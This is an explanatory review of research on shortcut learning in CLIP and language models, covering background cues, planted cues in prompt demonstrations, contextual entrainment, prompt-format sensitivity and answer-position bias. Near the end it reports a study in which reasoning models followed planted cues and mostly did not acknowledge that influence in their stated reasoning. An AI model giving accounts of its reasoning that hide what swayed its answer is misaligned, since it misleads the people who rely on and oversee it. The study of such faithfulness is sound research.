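Networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds or CelebA learn shortcuts from the biased images in those datasets. CLIP can classify images without training on the task, so its shortcuts come from pretraining, apart from errors due to the wording of the labels. CLIP is therefore a good test of the removal view's claim that large, varied image collections remove shortcuts.

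### How CLIP works

CLIP trains two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the method, the model has to predict which of 32,768 text snippets accompanied a given picture on the web. Training raises the similarity of the true pair and lowers that of the others. OpenAI trained the model on 400 million picture-text pairs.

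To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The answer is the label whose caption is most similar to the picture. If the similarities were 0.27 for the dog caption and 0.21 for the cat caption, the answer would be "dog".

This procedure does not separate an animal from its surroundings. If captions that mention polar bears usually accompany pictures of snow, detecting snow helps the model pick the right caption, and training reinforces this.

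In 2021 CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on. It also lost less accuracy under distribution shift. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

OpenAI suspected that models trained for a benchmark learn patterns that hold only on that benchmark. To test this, it used ImageNet's labels to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's image features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10% but did not raise average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. The classifier may have learned shortcuts from ImageNet, but also harmless habits of the people who labelled it.

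### The source of the pictures

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the use of text in training, the wording of the labels at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together. Earlier experiments with random subsets had ruled out size.

To isolate the effect of text, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels, so they traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and another of the same kind on the class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

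Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied pictures and removing most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on it have more effective robustness than ImageNet models. They started with a network that had learned from the YFCC-15M pictures without their captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the whole collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

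The other two explanations also failed. The researchers tried over a hundred ways of wording the labels. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses also did. Networks trained on ImageNet images with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

These comparisons are strong evidence that the source of the images matters more than the training method. They are weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because YFCC-15M and ImageNet differ in many ways and no experiment changed the diversity within one source. A web collection may also contain images like those in the shifted tests, such as sketches. A model could then do well on the tests because it trained on similar images, while still relying on spurious features.

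### Which properties carry over to fine-tuning

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the diversity of pretraining data directly in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained networks on different datasets and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, which has about 130,000 pictures of 182 animal species from automatic wildlife cameras. They then tested the networks on pictures from the same cameras and from new ones. A fixed camera always records the same background, so any link a network has learned between a place and a species no longer holds for pictures from a new camera.

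Networks pretrained on ImageNet had much higher effective robustness on this task than networks trained from scratch. The table gives the effect of changing the pretraining data.

| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer pictures | Lower; 25,000 still helped clearly, 5,000 gave about the same result as no pretraining |
| Broader labels for the same ImageNet pictures | Slightly lower with 232 labels instead of 1,000; still above no pretraining with 5 |
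| Only animals, or only objects | About the same |
| More classes but fewer pictures of each | No change |
| A third as many subclasses in each class | No change |
| iNaturalist (wildlife pictures) instead of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but above no pretraining |
| Realistic pictures from an image generator | The same with 150,000 pictures, slightly lower with 1 million |

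Ramanujan and colleagues found that the amount of data mattered most and variety hardly at all. Their study measured something different from Fang and colleagues', which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues tested models on versions of ImageNet's own task, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues tested networks after giving them all the same fine-tuning on another task. Ramanujan and colleagues also varied diversity only within fairly narrow limits, since a collection with a third of the dog breeds still shows dogs in thousands of places.

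After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they gained no extra effective robustness. This was true even of the models OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. The result suggests that web data helps less once a model has trained on images from the task itself, though it covers only one task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining did not raise effective robustness at all on some other datasets, and they do not know why iWildCam differs.

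### A test built from CLIP's own mistakes

Most of the tests that made CLIP look robust were built around ImageNet. One of them, ImageNet-A, contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Such a test works well for exposing the shortcuts that ImageNet models learn, but a model trained on web data may learn different ones.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from CLIP's mistakes. They chose a set of ImageNet animals and collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs and sorted the rest by background. They then ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on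 which CLIP was most accurate in a "common" group and those with the background on which it was least accurate in an "uncommon" group. The test has 45 animals, with 7,174 common photographs and 5,926 uncommon ones.

The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

The table gives the results for other models. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches. B, L and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after them is the patch width in pixels. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of 400 million and 2 billion captioned web pictures, and DataComp-1B is a more strictly filtered collection.

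| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
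| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and models trained on filtered data had smaller drops in accuracy, but training on five times as much data of the same kind barely helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can have the same biases as a smaller one.

They also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the cues in CounterAnimal. Among models with the ViT-B/16 design, accuracy dropped 10 points from common to uncommon backgrounds for the ImageNet model and 20 for the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. But this comparison exaggerates the difference. The test contains only backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy, so it is harder for CLIP models in the same way that ImageNet-A is harder for ImageNet models. Drops also shrink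 as models become more accurate overall. The CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and the ImageNet-trained VGG-11 were almost equally accurate on common backgrounds and only 3 points apart on uncommon ones. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 did slightly better than VGG-11. The test does establish that CLIP models share some weaknesses, whichever web dataset they were trained on.

### Why the training objective does not help

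Wang and colleagues also proved that CLIP's objective can leave a shortcut in place. In their simple case, the label y is +1 or −1 and each picture has two features. The core feature averages y and has noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature averages μa and has noise with a smaller standard deviation s, where a equals y in a share p of the training pairs. The captions reflect the same two features. If p is close to 1, the spurious feature is strong enough and the encoders are linear with enough inputs to fit every example, then CLIP's error rate on pictures where a and y differ is at least about

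1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²),

and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. For example, suppose σ is 1, s is 0.5 and the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, so μ is 2. With p almost 1, κ is −0.4, and the model gets at least about 66% of these counterexamples wrong.

The proof is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that the contrastive loss adds no robustness. But it assumes a nearly perfect correlation, which varied data should break, and it does not show how strong the correlations in web data are. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a weaker correlation. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each kind appearing on its own background colour 80% of the time. Training with captions made the model no more robust to new colours than training with labels, even when the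 captions named the colour.

### Is it the background or a harder picture?

Photographs of animals in unusual places may be harder to classify for reasons besides the background. Common photographs of flamingos show them at the water and uncommon ones show them against the sky, so the bird's pose probably changes along with the background.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, measured how much of the gap between the common and uncommon groups remains without the background. They used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, to cut out each animal, place it on plain grey and enlarge it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of it remained, so the uncommon photographs must be harder in other ways. The background may account for less than the other 6.5 points, because enlarging the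 animals may also have helped. In a second test, a version of CLIP received both the whole picture and the outline, and the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the gap has other causes, because the model could still use the background.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined individual errors instead. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, hides one group at a time from the model and measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred in about 2 and 3.4 of every 100 photographs, which explains less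 than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

This count probably understates the role of the background. Suppose snow adds to the score for "polar bear". On grass, the bear's score drops, and the model may choose a similar animal because of the bear's shape. The method would then attribute the error to the animal, although the model had been relying on snow. The method also counts only errors, so it misses cases where the model uses the background to get the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues themselves show one such case, a water ouzel that CLIP identified correctly from the surrounding water.

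They built a new test, COVAR, to separate the effect of the background from that of difficulty. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings each, changing the background while keeping the object nominally the same. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original pictures. Accuracy barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. This is better evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds, although editing can also make pictures look unnatural.

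Agarwal and colleagues ran 18 CLIP variants on these pictures, and the table gives results for five of them. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

| CLIP model | Training data | Accuracy | Share of errors from the background | Background errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
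| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 |

Larger models trained on the same data made about as many background errors. The smaller drop that Wang and colleagues found for larger models may therefore come partly from better recognition of difficult animals, not from less reliance on the background. Agarwal and colleagues say filtered data reduces reliance on the background, but here the reduction is under one picture in 100. They also recommend smaller patches. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, the background caused 14.2% of errors for a ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, and 23.6% for a ViT-B/32. OpenAI's models showed no such advantage, with 15.6% for the ViT-B/16 and 14.0% for the ViT-B/32.

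When the researchers shrank the object, the background's share of errors roughly doubled for most models. A smaller object occupies fewer patches, so the model has less evidence from it.

### Shortcuts that web data keeps or adds

CLIP still relies on some of ImageNet's shortcuts. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for cues in ImageNet by inspecting the features of a trained network that contributed most to each class. People judged 630 of these features to be spurious, such as rippling water for otters. The researchers then ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly they contained these cues. All 89 models they tested did worse on the pictures with the weakest cues, and CLIP models had the largest gaps. Those pictures may also be harder, as in CounterAnimal. But otters live near water, so web photographs should contain this correlation too.

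Learning from captions also teaches models to use cues that ordinary ImageNet models rarely use. OpenAI reported that CLIP learns to read text in images. This helps it match web images to captions, which often repeat that text, but it can mislead the model when the text does not name the object.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched CLIP models for such errors. They broke each picture's vector down into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and estimated how much each one contributed to the score for a label. They flagged cases in which a component contributed far more than it usually did for that class. People then inspected the flagged cases and found over 220 failures of four kinds:

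- labels with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- written text in the picture
- spurious visual cues

They then tested how well models of different sizes could tell real members of a class from these misleading pictures. Larger models did better, including on spurious visual cues, but still failed on written text and ambiguous labels. Adding "an image of" to the label helped with written text, but less with ambiguous words, because the prompt still didn't specify which meaning the user intended. An ambiguous label is not a spurious feature in the usual sense, since the picture may match one of the label's meanings.

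Dreyer and colleagues also compared CLIP's written labels with a classifier trained on the same image vectors. The classifier handled ambiguous labels and written text better, since it had learned each class from examples, but it was more vulnerable to spurious cues. They trained one such classifier to detect melanoma, using vectors from a CLIP model for skin images, and it learned to treat a red hue as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the test images, its accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Randomly varying the red component during training reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5. As with the networks fine-tuned on CelebA, varied pretraining did not protect the model from bias in the task's own data.

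Diverse web data seems to have removed some shortcuts and replaced others. It made models more accurate on ImageNet's shifted tests, probably in part because cues peculiar to ImageNet no longer predicted the right answer. But models still rely on cues that hold across the web, such as snow for polar bears, and now also on written text. CLIP relies on backgrounds less than its raw drops on CounterAnimal imply, but results on COVAR's edited pictures suggest that it does rely on them. Nobody has measured reliance on all cues together, so we don't know how much the total has fallen.

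## Misleading patterns in the examples given in a prompt

The examples in a prompt can fit a shortcut as well as they fit the intended rule. Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews by sentiment and puts eight labelled reviews in the prompt, four positive and four negative. If all four positive reviews happen to contain the word "movie" and none of the negative ones do, the rule "answer positive if the review contains 'movie'" fits the examples as well as the sentiment rule does.

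| Review | Sentiment rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|
| The eight demonstrations | 8 of 8 right | 8 of 8 right |
| "A wonderful movie" | Positive | Positive |
| "This movie was dull and an hour too long" | Negative | Positive |
| "A wonderful film" | Positive | Negative |

A ninth demonstration that was negative and contained "movie" would separate the rules, since the word rule would get it wrong.

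Such accidents are common because prompts contain few examples. A feature that occurs in half of all reviews, whatever their sentiment, has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating four positive reviews from four negative ones. With 100 independent features of this kind, such as length or final punctuation, the chance that at least one does so is more than half.

### Planted words and sentences

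In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave each model four demonstrations and planted a cue in the ones with a particular label. The cues included meaningless strings of letters, symbols, common and rare words, a neutral sentence such as "This is a shortcut", and a Shakespearean or biblical style. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell.

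The accuracy of the larger of two GPT-2 models fell from 63.5% to 22.0% on one set of film reviews when the cue was a common word. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was evidently following the word. When the researchers put the cue only in the demonstrations or only in the test texts, accuracy usually changed by less than five points, so the cue had not simply made the reviews harder to understand.

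Including the cue in just one of eight demonstrations lowered accuracy. The effect was strongest when the cue came at the end of the text. It grew when the researchers repeated the cue and shrank as they added demonstrations. Choosing the demonstrations that worked best on ordinary reviews did not help.

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on planted cues, but the evidence is mixed. The smaller GPT-2 model scored about 50% on sentiment even without a cue, so a cue could not lower its accuracy much. The table averages the results for OPT, a family of models from Meta. The classification tasks were judging sentiment and detecting offensive posts. In the extraction tasks, the model had to find a film director's name or a departure date. The cue marked the answer in the demonstrations but a wrong word in the test.

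| OPT model | Classification accuracy without cue | Drop with word cue (points) | Drop with sentence cue (points) | Drop in extraction tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

The word cue hurt the largest model most, but the sentence cue hurt all four models about equally. In extraction, the larger models' scores dropped less. With the sentence cue, the largest model was still slightly more accurate than the smallest because it started from a higher score.

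### When models choose the intended feature

Tang and colleagues' demonstrations fitted two rules, like the ambiguous fine-tuning data in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used prompts to study the same question of which rule a model prefers. In one test, the demonstrations labelled "1" were positive film reviews and those labelled "0" were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed which rule it had adopted.

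In one experiment, two versions of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 received 16 demonstrations: the base model and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred to classify text by sentiment rather than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of particular words. On natural language inference and question answering, the base model tended to prefer shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 preferred the intended feature. Neither had a clear preference between the toxicity of a comment and, for example, the religion it mentioned.

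These results fit badly with a simple rule that larger models take more shortcuts, because GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of the largest OPT model and usually followed sentiment. But the experiments also differed in that Tang and colleagues used fewer demonstrations and put an artificial cue in a fixed position, which they found made the cue more effective. The difference between the two GPT-3 models could come from instruction training or from their different pretraining data.

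Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models. The table shows the effect on how often the models followed the intended feature, averaged over all tasks except sentiment.

| Prompt | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations, labels "0" and "1" | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Meaningful label words, such as "toxic" | +11.9 points | +7.1 points |
| An instruction naming the feature | +1.6 | +12.2 |
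| An explanation with each demonstration | +14.4 | +6.9 |
| Some demonstrations that fit only the intended rule | +12.9 | +9.4 |

Counterexamples in the prompt helped, but not much more than better label words. Models with a strong preference were also hard to steer. Text-davinci-002 kept answering by sentiment even when the instruction or the demonstrations pointed to punctuation. A strong preference therefore protects a model from accidental cues, but it also makes the model harder to steer when the user wants to sort by punctuation.

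### Cues in the question itself

A model may also use a shortcut that it already had before reading the demonstrations. The Shortcut Suite, the set of tests that Yuan and colleagues built, checks for this by putting the cue in the test question. Its demonstrations are three random pairs from MNLI. It covers six shortcuts. Two are the HANS shortcuts already described, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise or copies an unbroken stretch of it. The other four are:

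- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase within the premise, as in "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited".
- **Negation:** the hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red".
- **Position:** a phrase such as "and red is red" appears five times at the start or end of a sentence.
- **Style:** the premise is in biblical English.

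The constituent test also comes from HANS. The table gives the Llama 2 chat models' average accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of the three HANS tests.

| Llama 2 chat model | Direct answer, no demonstrations | Direct answer, three demonstrations | Step by step, no demonstrations | Step by step, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 56.0% | 40.7% | 38.2% |
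| 13 billion | 16.3% | 24.3% | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| 70 billion | 43.1% | 2.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

These three tests only partly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models use shortcuts more. When the models answered directly, accuracy declined steadily with size only if the prompt included demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model did worst and the largest did best.

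The smallest model was close to guessing, since it got only 58.6% of the entailment pairs right with the same prompt. Its 56.0% therefore doesn't mean that it understood the sentences better. The largest got almost all of the entailment pairs right because it answered "entailment" nearly every time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models can pick up a bias even from three random demonstrations with no planted cue.

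When the prompt had demonstrations, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs from 2.8% to 52.9%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored between 71% and 99% on these pairs across the tests when it answered directly after three demonstrations. Its main weakness was negation. Without demonstrations, an irrelevant true statement at the end of the hypothesis lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. With that statement included, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 58.3%, and adding demonstrations raised it to 67.3%.

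### Copying words from the context

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, a simpler effect of the prompt that involves no labels or demonstrations. It is a language model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in its context, whether or not they are relevant. If the prompt is "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", the model gives "Calculator" a higher score as the next word than it would without the first sentence.

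The score here is the logit, the number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts the numbers into probabilities. For a token t, the effect of the context is

Δₜ = logit(t | context) − logit(t | no context).

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, if the other token's logit stays the same. The researchers measured Δ for the right answer and for a distractor, a wrong word that the context mentions, on questions about 47 kinds of fact. They then fitted a power law to the distractor's boost E as a function of the number of parameters N:

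E(N) = a · Nᵇ.

A model with ten times as many parameters has a boost 0.47 times as large if b is −0.330, and 1.65 times as large if b is +0.217. The table gives the results for Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and the exponents for a second family, Pythia.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Boost at 111 million | Boost at 13 billion | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
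|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related fact: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Unrelated fact: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word: "Calculator." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the boost from the false claim fell about fourfold, while the boost from the random word more than doubled. Kukreja and colleagues therefore describe the largest models as four times more resistant to false claims and twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. The preprint lists six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but the published abstract gives the range as 14 million to 12 billion.

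A larger boost for a random word does not mean that the model is more likely to output it. After a random word, the right answer's logit was 5.5 above the distractor's in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.2 above it in the largest, because the larger model's better recall of the answers outweighed the extra boost. For false claims, the answer with the higher average logit changed with model size. The false answer led by 5.5 in the smallest model, and the right answer led by 1.0 in the largest.

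Kukreja and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to larger models being better both at reproducing patterns from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A larger model is more likely to know that Munich is not Germany's capital, so it can discount the claim. The word "calculator" makes no claim that a model could reject, so only the improvement in copying affects the result. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment measured only the models' outputs and did not look for separate mechanisms inside them.

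A planted cue is more like the random word than the false claim, since nothing a model learned in pretraining rules out "movie" marking positive reviews in this particular prompt. In the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that larger models may be more exposed because they can use more demonstrations to learn a new link between inputs and labels, which also helps them learn a misleading one. This ability can also help against older shortcuts. In *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that models memorise links between a task, a feature and a label, and reduced the models' reliance on these links by encouraging them to learn from the prompt.

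It is unclear how far the entrainment trends extend. In Cerebras-GPT, the boosts for the false claim and the random word changed little above 2.7 billion parameters, but in Pythia they kept changing. Kukreja and colleagues did not test frontier models, and neither model family had post-training.

### Newer models

Some tasks with misleading demonstrations are no longer difficult. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, named misleading demonstrations as one cause. In one winning task, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. In every demonstration, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the outcome predicts the answer as well as the expected value does. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, a player with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 might happen to win, but should still have declined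 the bet because its expected loss was $89.50.

Before the full report appeared, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had found that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the betting task and on another whose demonstrations have misleading answers. Most scores were nearly perfect, whether the models reasoned briefly or at length.

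Gema and colleagues also found that demonstrations can weaken a spurious association. They asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor (its correlation with real grades was 0.73), but without demonstrations the models gave too much weight to sleep and stress. With 8 or 16 real students as examples, every model's error fell, and the predictions followed study time more closely.

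Planted cues still changed some answers from reasoning models in early 2025. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models easy multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option. They then asked a harder question with the square beside an option that might be wrong. In another test, a demonstration gave the wrong answer to a question that the model then had to answer. Across all their cues, including some that were not demonstrations, the reasoning models switched to the suggested answer about 10% to 30% of the time, while random variation changed 1% to 5% of answers.

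When the black square did change an answer, the reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 17% to 35% of cases, against 3% for the best model without reasoning training. In one case, Gemini reasoned that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples. That is a sensible reading when the square has marked the right option in every example. Unlike a dataset, a prompt comes from someone who may have put the pattern there on purpose, so a model that follows it has not necessarily misunderstood the task.

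Researchers have tried to train this behaviour away. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested versions of Gemma and Llama, open models from Google and Meta, on cues that included marked squares and wrongly labelled demonstrations. The training made the models follow cues less but did not make them better at telling which cues to follow.

The paper also reports that both models often answered every demonstration in turn before reaching the real question, so a program that read only the first line recorded the answer to the first demonstration. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma's held-out average from 0.596 to 0.546. For the original Llama with the square cue, the score was 0.065 if the researchers counted these lists of answers as no answer and 0.539 if they left out the lists that never reached the real question.

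## Prompt formatting, irrelevant text and suggested answers

A prompt also contains cues outside its demonstrations. Some clearly should not affect the answer, such as the punctuation between a question and its options, or an unrelated sentence at the start. It is less clear whether a model should ignore a remark like "a professor thinks the answer is C", because the professor may be right.

### The layout of a prompt

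In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on layout alone. They defined a set of interchangeable formats that differ in the punctuation after a field name, the separator between fields, capitalization and option label style. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE: … || ANSWER: …" are two formats of the same prompt. The instruction, field names and demonstrations stayed the same.

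For each task they sampled ten formats and computed the spread, a model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst. Testing every format on every question takes many model runs, so their tool, FormatSpread, uses half of a fixed budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. In each search, it tests formats on a few questions at a time and gives further questions mostly to the formats that still look like they could be the one it is searching for.

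In a 2023 study, the median spread between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, and for Llama-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. Llama-2-70B also had large spreads. When one of the two Llama models beat the other by at least two points with one format, the other won by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a median spread of 6.4 points. It was probably less sensitive than the open models, because its spread was measured over more formats (320), and trying more formats can only widen the spread.

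Other results on size are mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did better on average than the 7-billion one, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still sensitive to it.

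Some of this sensitivity comes from scoring. A program that looks for an answer in a fixed place gives the model no credit for a correct answer placed elsewhere. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers four models, seven tasks and 140,000 answers, and reports that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from how often the program could read the answer. Sclar and colleagues also found larger spreads when an answer had to begin with the expected text than when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the valid options.

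### The order of the answer options

In a multiple-choice test, an answer's position should carry no information about whether it is right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer to each of about 14,000 questions in position A, then B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst positions for seven of their eight models, with the "thinking" mode, in which some models reason at length before answering, turned off.

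| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five demonstrations | Step by step | Step by step, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
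| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but above 8 billion parameters the gap does not shrink steadily as models grow. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than size did, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap shrank further in thinking mode.

Good results in English did not always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 points in any of the five languages tested.

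The options always appeared in alphabetical order, so the experiment does not separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which the label mattered more than the position. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. This difference suggests that the preference comes from how developers built each model rather than from a regularity shared by all web text.

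### Unrelated instructions and typing errors

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that are unrelated to a task but still change how well a model does it. A language model wrote 24 candidate instructions, such as ones about a persona or a ritual, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" for mathematics. The researchers kept the five that gave the target model the highest accuracy and had the language model write variations on them. They repeated this for three rounds, then tested the best prompt on new questions.

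With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the unrelated prompts averaged 42.7% across seven benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for the best general-purpose prompt. With Qwen3.5-27B, they averaged 73.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for PromptWizard, a tool that tunes a relevant prompt to each benchmark. So the larger model was no less sensitive to irrelevant text.

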